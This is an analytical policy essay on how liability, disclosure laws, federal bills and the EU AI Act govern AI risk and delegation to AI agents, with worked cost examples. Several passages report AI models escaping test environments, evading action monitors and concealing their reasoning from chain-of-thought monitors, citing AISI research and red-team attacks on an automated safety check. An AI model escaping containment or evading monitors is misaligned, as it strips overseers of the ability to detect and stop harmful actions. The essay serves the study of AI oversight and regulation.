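In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues thought a careless developer could plausibly be liable in three hypothetical cases. In the first, researchers test a model by asking it to write a computer worm, which escapes and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a criminal writes a worm with the help of a model that lacks proper safeguards.

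The case of the criminal's worm is probably the hardest of these to predict. Courts often excuse a defendant if they consider someone else's crime unforeseeable. AI companies have publicly acknowledged that people may misuse their models, which makes that defence harder. But some courts have protected gun makers even against claims over foreseeable misuse. Each state also has its own tort law, so the same claim could succeed in one state and fail in another. By Kolstad and colleagues' analysis, a developer that cannot predict what courts will demand may take too much care or too little.

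Courts could also hold developers strictly liable on the ground that building advanced AI is abnormally dangerous, because only a few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. However, courts rarely recognize new abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually don't apply the doctrine to the maker of a dangerous object after it has been sold. The doctrine therefore fits a computer worm that escapes from a laboratory better than a model already released to customers. It probably wouldn't cover most deployers, because using AI is now very common.

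Product liability is partly strict in many states, but it covers only products. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software counts as a product, and the most common answer was that it does not unless it comes inside a physical object.

Some courts have held companies responsible for what their AI tells the public. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, describes how Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised, even though the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers. Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the legal agent of whoever deploys it. That would give victims a clear defendant, but a small deployer may be unable to pay for large harms, and the rule doesn't settle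 what the model's developer owes.

Van der Merwe and colleagues call tort law's role important but "subsidiary". Tort law deals poorly with very large and untraceable harms, and it develops slowly. A suit can take years, and most end in a settlement that sets no precedent. Judges and juries also depend on expert witnesses, many of whom may have ties to the companies. But courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and a company would find it harder to capture many courts than one agency.

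Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, but they want tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to supplement it afterwards. Shavell's analysis supports that ranking for catastrophic harm, but not for a $50 million hack that investigators can trace to Google, which can easily pay the damages and knows its own systems better than an inspector would.

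### The Trump administration's case for liability

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration treated liability as the main tool for governing AI. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider existing liability law more effective than new rules. President Trump has rejected new safeguards and said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

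Federal lawsuits, like California's suit against OpenAI, could help when victims don't sue, but not when a company can't pay. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

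The administration has not relied on liability alone. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, a new federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. The disclosure demand resembles regulation, but the task force specified no penalty, so it is hard for a company to judge the consequences of reporting late.

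Some senators from both parties have called for new civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The threat of prison can deter an executive whose company could never pay the damages, so criminal liability would partly solve the problem of judgment-proof firms. But prosecutors usually have to prove what the accused knew or intended, which is difficult when an AI agent has done something nobody asked for.

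A House Democrat has separately drafted a bill to make it easier for victims to sue developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports. The bill would raise the probability of suit, q, but not a developer's assets, y.

### Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Legislators in several states then turned from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over the bill (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

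California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control. The definition would not cover $5 billion of damage that an AI system did through a million separate small errors.

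The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That total includes later stages of training, which partly answers Ball's complaint that thresholds miss reasoning models. The law would still not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

California's SB 53 requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law does not set a safety standard that models must meet. The state can fine a developer for not following its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise less in it.

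The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million (California Legislature, 2025). The California State Senate says the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. Employees who report dangers can sue if their employer retaliates (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*), but accident victims have to rely on ordinary tort law.

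These fines apply only to developers above the $500 million threshold, although smaller developers of covered models must also report critical safety incidents and publish basic information. This exemption conflicts with Shavell's analysis, in which regulation is most valuable for firms too poor to pay damages. Few such firms can afford 10²⁶ operations today, so the gap may be small for now. The legislature noted that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks later and require another law.

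The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape like that of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which injured nobody, would count only if it caused catastrophic damage or if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As first passed, it prohibited developers from deploying a model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. That version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50. In March 2026 the state replaced this text with one closer to California's, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million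 and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Neither version lets victims sue under the act.

New York's law is stricter than California's in some ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and regulators can write further rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Illinois has since enacted a similar law, SB 315, which also requires large developers to undergo independent audits, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. An outside auditor can check whether a company is keeping its commitments, but not necessarily whether those commitments are adequate.

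The California and New York legislatures both wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Neither law defines due care, so the courts will have to define it.

### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government power to stop a dangerous model. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The House sent it to committee on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending there in September.

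The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a bill that uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as California but would require a report of any loss of control, even if no one was hurt. A developer with at least $1 billion in recent AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and could not avoid fines simply by promising very little. A developer with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also need a licensed outside body to assess its safety continuously.

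That body would check whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a weaker test than Shavell's. Suppose a model is worth $100 billion to society and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. It passes because its expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer could pass without taking a $1 billion precaution that would halve the risk and so prevent $5 billion of expected harm.

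If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, renewable after a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, which would give the developer a reason to produce the missing safety evidence during the suspension. The power would do little against a danger that builds up slowly and is never imminent.

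The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits and report incidents. It targets laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. It would preserve generally applicable laws, which should include ordinary negligence, so complying with the act would not by itself protect a developer from suits.

Senators have discussed a different approach. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that developers would owe a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and that federal courts would have a role if the government wanted to block a release. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).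 The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

This in effect applies a negligence standard before an accident, so officials and judges would have to decide what is reasonable without an accident to examine. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by late September and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

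### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is mainly ex ante regulation. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test and secure them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole and does not require a single incident or a minimum number of deaths. The act could therefore cover diffuse harms that the American definitions exclude, if the European Commission enforces it that way.

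Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the fines do not go to victims.

Separate duties, including risk management and human oversight, cover high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and medical devices. These duties do not yet apply. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Even then, the regime will rely largely on manufacturers' own declarations that they have complied, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center points out.

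The revised Product Liability Directive applies after harm has occurred. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly defines software as a product, a question American courts have yet to settle. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can usually claim from an importer or another representative inside it, which helps with the cross-border cases that Tran describes.

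The directive also makes cases easier to prove. Courts can order a company to hand over evidence. If a claim is too technically complex for the victim to prove in full, a court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm, provided the victim shows that this is likely. The old directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect at €70 million or more, but the new one does not.

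Developers cannot pay more than they own, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive does not require them to carry insurance. People can claim compensation under it for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but businesses cannot claim for lost profits. A developer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Countries may restrict this defence, but where they don't, it could well cover the first catastrophe of a new kind.

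The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made fault easier to prove in claims that product liability does not cover, such as a claim against an employer whose hiring software discriminated. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of a careless deployer therefore still depend on each member state's fault rules.

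### Small fines and large losses

California's maximum fine of $1 million is a thousandth of the smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic under its law. To deter violations, the expected fine only has to exceed the cost of obeying the rule, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the fine is too small.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue has promised to run a safety test before releasing a model. The test would delay the release by 30 days, at a cost of $20 million. For the table, suppose also that skipping the test counts as one violation under each law, and that under the FRONTIER Act the violation continues for 30 days.

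| Law | Maximum fine | Share of a $1 billion loss | Chance of a fine needed to make the test worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.1% | Even certainty is not enough |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.3% | Even certainty is not enough |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $30 million | 3% | 67% |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 30% | 7% |

A fine of $1 million is probably enough to make a company publish a document, but it is not enough to make the company delay a valuable product. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for defying an emergency order is much larger, at up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be a crime.

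Supporters of the state laws can reply that disclosure matters more than the fines. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes disclosure as a source of information that later policy will need. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that negligence law may perversely lead companies to avoid investigating or recording a danger, for fear that victims will use the records in court. Disclosure may also correct this problem.

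Disclosure could also make lawsuits more effective. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and a company that broke its own published promise would probably struggle to defend its conduct. Suppose a $20 million test would reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident by 3 percentage points, preventing $30 million of expected harm. A developer with a 50% chance of having to pay for the accident would save only $15 million in expected damages by running the test, so it would skip the test even if doing so brought a certain $1 million fine. If disclosure raised the chance of having to pay to 80%, the saving would be $24 million and the developer would run the test. In this example, disclosure adds nine times as much to the developer's incentive as the fine does.

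The reply is much less persuasive when the harm would exceed a developer's assets. Suppose the test would instead reduce the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, preventing $100 million of expected harm. A developer with $100 billion to lose would save at most $10 million in expected damages, even if disclosure made a successful suit certain. Avoiding the $1 million fine would raise its savings to $11 million, still less than the test's $20 million cost. Disclosure would then help only if it led customers, investors or the government to act, and SB 53 does not let California stop a model because of the dangers its developer discloses.

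Victims may not see the most useful information. California exempts incident reports and companies' assessments of internal risks from its public records law, and developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. From 2027 the state must publish an annual summary of incidents, which could help legislators judge whether the law needs strengthening. The details must be anonymised and combined, so victims could not use the summary to find out whom to sue.

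## What this implies for handing decisions to AI

The disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois let firms decide how much work to hand over to AI. A firm that expects to pay for failures has a reason to delegate cautiously, but that reason can be strong enough for small potential harms and far too weak for large ones.

### A human check that costs $20 million a year

Suppose a firm employs people to review an AI system's decisions before they take effect. Ending the reviews would save the firm $20 million a year but add a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that does $100 billion of harm to outsiders. The added expected harm is $100 million a year, so ending them would leave society $80 million a year worse off on average.

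The firm has $5 billion in assets and a 50% chance of facing a successful suit. Its expected liability is 0.001 × 0.5 × $5 billion, or $2.5 million a year. It therefore removes the check and gains $17.5 million.

The firm would keep the check only if

(added chance of accident) × q × min(h, y) ≥ yearly saving

Here a firm would keep the check only if the chance of a suit (q) times its assets reached $20 billion. It would need assets of $20 billion if a suit were certain, and $40 billion if the chance were 50%. If the chance were below 20%, even the richest firm would remove the check, because ordinary damages never exceed the $100 billion of harm.

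A negligence rule that counted the check as due care would give the firm a stronger reason to keep it. Even then, this firm would keep the check only if the yearly chance of an accident without it were at least 0.8%, eight times the amount by which the check reduces that chance.

### When the firm should remove the check

If removing the check raised the yearly chance of the accident by less than 1 in 5,000, the added expected harm would be below $20 million a year, and the firm would be right to remove it. A rule requiring the check would then waste money.

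A regulator will not be able to tell from accident records whether the added risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5,000. After n years without an accident, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 3/n. Showing that the risk was below 1 in 5,000 would take about 15,000 accident-free years. Even 1,000 firms running the same system would need 15 years, and they would probably have replaced it long before then.

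It is easier to estimate how often the AI system would take a disastrous action if nobody intervened, and what share of those actions the reviewers stop. Suppose the system would take one such action every 500 years on average.

| Share the reviewers stop | Yearly risk added by removing them | Added expected harm | Is the check worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | Yes |
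| 13.6% | About 1 in 3,700 | $27 million | Yes |
| 5% | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | No |

The two lower shares come from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code lets an AI agent write and run software, and it used to ask the user's permission for many of its actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

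An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. If those rates held in the example, replacing the reviewers with the automated check would cut expected harm from about $173 million a year to $22 million. Removing the human check without a replacement is a very different decision, so a regulator has to ask what will replace it.

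Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. An engineer who knows that a town lies below the dam might read each request more carefully than the testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. But the method is useful even if the figures do not apply in other settings. A regulator could require firms to insert harmless fake dangers into their reviewers' work and report how many the reviewers catch, which would produce evidence before anyone was harmed.

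Some uncertainty will remain. Suppose the regulator thinks the check either removes the full 1-in-1,000 risk or does nothing. The check costs $20 million and, if it works, prevents $100 million of expected harm, so requiring it is worthwhile if the regulator thinks it has at least a 20% chance of working.

### Four kinds of delegation

Shavell's considerations point in different directions for different uses of AI. The table adds reversibility.

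| Use of AI | Who knows the risk | Can the firm pay? | Chance of suit | Can anyone undo the harm? | Main tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service agent | The deployer, largely from complaints | Nearly always | Low for one small loss, higher if victims combine | Usually, with a refund | Liability |
| Automated securities trading | Firms know their software, regulators see the whole market | For most errors, but not for a market crash | High for direct customers, low for other investors | Mostly, since the losses are financial | Automatic limits, with liability |
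| Agent controlling a power grid | Split between operator, developer and regulator | Not for a long blackout | Fairly high, but courts may limit claims | Power returns, but lost lives do not | Ex ante rules, with liability |
| Society-wide reliance on AI for decisions | Nobody | No | Close to zero | Possibly not | Legislation |

Liability should usually be enough for an AI customer service agent. Suppose one reply in 1,000 wrongly costs a customer $200, and a person could review each reply for $2. The expected harm is 20 cents per reply, so compulsory review would cost ten times as much as it could save. The firm can find errors through complaints and compensate customers, as Air Canada did when its chatbot promised a discount. Very small losses may still need a class action or a public prosecutor. The conclusion changes if the agent can access every customer's bank details, because a single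 failure could then do far more damage than a bad reply.

Trading software can lose more in a few minutes than a customer service agent could in years. The trading firm bears much of that loss, which gives it a reason to be careful. But a sudden fall in prices can also hurt investors who have never dealt with the firm and would struggle to trace their losses to it. A limit on the firm's orders protects them without requiring anyone to work out how much each investor lost.

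The power grid needs ex ante regulation because a utility may be unable to pay for the harm from a major blackout. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute names critical national infrastructure among the high-stakes settings where firms may use AI agents. If a week-long blackout cost each of 10 million people $200 a day, the losses would total $14 billion. A utility with $5 billion could pay for just over a third of that, and judges sometimes limit liability for such widespread losses. The utility still knows its own grid better than regulators do, so they should set the outer limits in advance and leave routine settings to the utility.

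Liability does not work for society-wide reliance on AI, because no firm would expect to pay for the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Even if their forecast is wrong, choices that look reversible to each organisation's managers can be irreversible when every organisation makes them. A welfare office that dismisses its trained staff can hire replacements from other offices if its AI system fails, but if every office has dismissed its staff, there is nobody to hire. A legislature could therefore require a minimum number of trained staff across the whole system. The case for this requirement is that it keeps open the option of returning to human staff at modest cost, so it would weaken if the cost were high or if people could relearn the work quickly.

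### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

American regulators wrote rules for delegating decisions to fast software well before the current generation of AI. In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, published *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, which sets out a rule for brokers that can send orders directly to a stock exchange. The SEC was worried that trading algorithms could place more than 1,000 orders a second. At 1,000 orders a second and $6,000 an order, an algorithm that malfunctioned for two minutes could place $720 million of orders by mistake.

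Nobody can approve 1,000 orders a second, so the rule relies on automatic controls. Before orders reach the market, these controls must block any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that look like errors. The broker alone must control them, even when the orders come from a customer. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Brokers had to comply from July 2011. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital incorrectly installed new code in its order-routing software, which triggered a defective function it had left in place for years. SEC (2013) found that the software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted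 on them.

The loss fell on Knight itself and pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Liability can at most make a firm treat other people's losses like its own. Knight already had that incentive and still lacked basic safeguards, such as a check that compared the orders leaving its software with the orders that had gone in. One accident does not prove that incentives in general are too weak, since careful firms have accidents too, but such a check would probably have cost far less than the $460 million Knight lost.

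Knight is not a clear success for regulation either. The rule had been in force for a year, but the SEC brought its first case under it only after Knight's loss, and the $12 million penalty was less than 3% of that loss. According to the SEC's order, Knight had mostly used its yearly review to list existing controls and check that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. Its chief executive had also not certified in 2012 that the controls complied with the rule, which an inspector could have found by reading one document. For a rule like this to work, someone has to test the controls before anything goes wrong.

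The precedent fits some AI systems better than others. Payments and megawatts are easy to count, like dollars, shares and orders, but it is much harder to write a numerical limit for an agent that drafts welfare decisions or edits software.

### Limits on what a system may do

Where a limit is possible, it has an advantage over human review because it reduces the size of the harm, so the regulator needs to know less about how often the AI will fail. Suppose the firm in the opening example could remove its human check only if it restricted the system so that the worst accident would cost $10 billion instead of $100 billion. Removing the check would then add $10 million of expected harm but save $20 million, so society would gain.

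*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes controlling what data a system can reach from controlling what it may infer, which tools it may use and what actions it may take. A dam owner might let an agent read every sensor and recommend any setting but open the gates only within a fixed range. Equipment that the agent cannot alter has to enforce that range. A limit written only into the agent's instructions would offer little assurance, since OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026.

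Regulators can also require staged release, in which a system gets more authority only after it has done well with less. An AI agent for a power grid might first give advice, then control one district, and later a region. Staged release is good for finding common faults but reveals little about rare ones. If 100 districts ran the agent for three years without an accident, that would show only that the yearly risk per district was below about 1%. Regulators should therefore treat a clean trial as permission for the next stage, but keep the limits on the worst outcome.

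Being able to shut a system down limits the harm once something has gone wrong. If Knight's losses built up evenly, they grew by about $10 million a minute, and an automatic cut-off after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. Switching off an agent that runs a power grid is harder, because somebody or something still has to run the grid. A shutdown rule for the grid should therefore require a working fallback and regular practice in using it.

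### Human oversight and approval fatigue

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out the postponed duty of human oversight for high-risk AI systems (European Commission, *Article 14*). Developers, whom the act calls providers, must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it in a safe state. Oversight must also match the system's risks and autonomy.

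For most systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

Critics object that human approval easily becomes a formality. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but the experiment with planted dangers suggests that many people had stopped reading. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the problem worsens with time because people who rely on AI lose the skills they need to supervise it. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper about the "irony of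 automation", in which operators get less practice as the machine does more, yet must still take over in the hardest cases. A grid engineer who has not balanced supply and demand by hand for five years may be little use when the agent fails.

Asking for more approvals can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks its reviewer five questions with one that asks 300. The reviewer reads the five carefully, but by the end of the 300 is clicking "approve" out of habit and lets a malicious action through. The comparison illustrates a computer model of fatigue, not a study of real reviewers, but Anthropic's testers showed the same decline. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that scrutiny can fade unnoticed long before any failure gets through. During that time, the firm can truthfully report that a person approved every decision.

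This objection is strong against rules that only require a person to click a button, but weaker against rules that require approval of a few important decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans for a whole task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. That gap may partly reflect taste, but people were clearly not approving plans automatically. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents that pause before consequential actions and resume only after a person has made an explicit, recorded decision. It also reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt agents more often, so they may be supervising differently rather than less.

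Mitchell and colleagues would divide the work of keeping reviewers alert between developers and deployers. Developers would build in deliberate pauses and displays that help people follow what an agent is doing. Deployers would rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their professional skills in use. Regulators could add a test of how many planted dangers reviewers catch. If reviewers catch only 5%, the firm should have to redesign the review or narrow the system's authority, however many approvals it has on file.

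### When monitoring gets harder

If people cannot follow thousands of actions, other AI systems can watch for the dangerous ones. This is already common, but it may become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and that they can better control what their written reasoning shows. Both changes give less information to monitors that read this reasoning. When told in tests to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models also evaded a monitor of their actions more often than earlier ones. The technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

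In the earlier example, an AI monitor that stops 89% of disastrous actions leaves $22 million of expected harm a year. If it stopped only 60% of those actions by newer models, expected harm would rise to $80 million. An approval based on last year's tests could therefore be wrong for this year's model, even if the firm changed nothing else. Regulators should require new tests whenever a firm replaces the model, and reduce the system's authority if its monitor has become less effective.

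Monitors can also improve. After the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's automated check, Anthropic strengthened the check, and its miss rate on those synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It is uncertain whether monitors will keep up with the models. A cap on payments or a physical limit on a dam's gates depends much less on whether they do, because it works without anyone knowing why the agent acted.

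Weaker monitoring also undermines liability, so it is no reason to prefer lawsuits to rules. Investigators who cannot reconstruct what an agent did will find it harder to prove who was at fault, so q falls. If q fell from 50% to 25% in the opening example, the firm's expected liability would drop from $2.5 million to $1.25 million.

### Developer or deployer

As AI systems act more independently, or as developers come to know much more about them than users do, more of the inexpensive precautions against harm are available to the developer and fewer to the user. Trout cites research by Buiten and colleagues suggesting that developers can usually prevent harm at lower cost than the firms using their systems. A developer can also fix a fault once for everybody. Suppose correcting a model costs its developer $50 million, while each of its 1,000 deployers could guard against the same fault for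 $1 million. Together, the deployers would spend $1 billion, 20 times as much as the developer.

The deployer decides how much authority to give the system. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) notes that a system that can only read data may need few controls, while one that can change settings and act on them needs preventive controls and good records. If a dam's owner uses a general model to operate the gates, the owner knows what lies downstream, which the model's developer does not, and can limit what the system does with the gates for very little money. The choice of how much authority to give matters more when the system is more autonomous, because nobody will be approving each action afterwards.

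Making only the developer or only the firm using its model liable would weaken the other's incentive to prevent harm. If only the firm in the opening example could be liable, it would pay a developer at most $2.5 million a year for an improvement that prevented $100 million of expected harm. If only the developer were liable, as Trout proposes for catastrophes, the firm would have little legal reason to limit what the system could do. The developer or its insurer could impose limits by contract, but would then have to inspect how thousands of customers used the model.

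Courts might also blame the wrong person. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which liability falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control. If an employer asks one employee to review 300 requests from an AI system, and the last one approved causes harm, the employee could easily be blamed. Punishing the employee would not correct the employer's decision to give one person so many requests to review.

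*Embodied AI* (2025) recommends naming a responsible party for robots in advance, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does with its "Authorised Self-Driving Entity". Victims would then know whom to sue. Naming one party need not relieve others of their duties. Under the SEC's trading rule, a broker is responsible for the controls and may hand specific ones to a customer only if that customer is also a registered broker and can operate them more effectively. A similar rule for AI could make the deployer responsible for the authority it grants the model, and the developer responsible for faults in the model and for providing the means to monitor and stop it.

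Article 14 also divides oversight between developer and deployer, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that its focus on developers does not adequately address how design and context lead people to over-rely on AI. Contracts can also change how responsibility is divided, and Kretschmer and colleagues would bar developers from using them to pass on their duty to correct unlawful results. For open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, they would hold the deployer who adapts the model liable first, though that deployer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

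### Rivals and governments abroad

A national rule on delegation may move danger abroad instead of reducing it. Suppose the rule drives a quarter of the firm's business to a foreign rival with no human check. It would still prevent $75 million of expected harm a year from the business that stays, at a cost of $15 million. The rule is still worthwhile unless the lost business was worth more to the country than the $60 million difference. If nearly all the business left, the rule would achieve very little.

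Regulators can reduce this problem where foreign firms need access to the domestic market. The SEC's rule applies to orders that a broker sends to an American exchange for a customer, so its limits also cover customers abroad. A grid regulator could likewise restrict any agent connected to the national grid, wherever its developer is based. This works for products sold or used inside the country, but not for a foreign laboratory's internal research, a foreign army's weapons, or a pathogen that crosses the border.

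In Tan's model of a race towards a shared catastrophe, a country that holds back alone is still exposed to its rival's mistake, so an international agreement is worth much more than a national rule. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants people to be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers to report incidents quickly, and independent experts to check how developers manage the risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on these points during its G20 presidency in 2027. The proposal leaves open how countries would verify each other's compliance, which matters most for military and other secret systems.

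Liability is no better than regulation at binding foreign governments. It is also a weak restraint on a government's own use of AI, even at home. If an agency removes a human check and later has to pay damages, the money comes from taxpayers, not from the officials who made the decision. A legislature can still require its own agencies to keep the check, without needing another country's consent.
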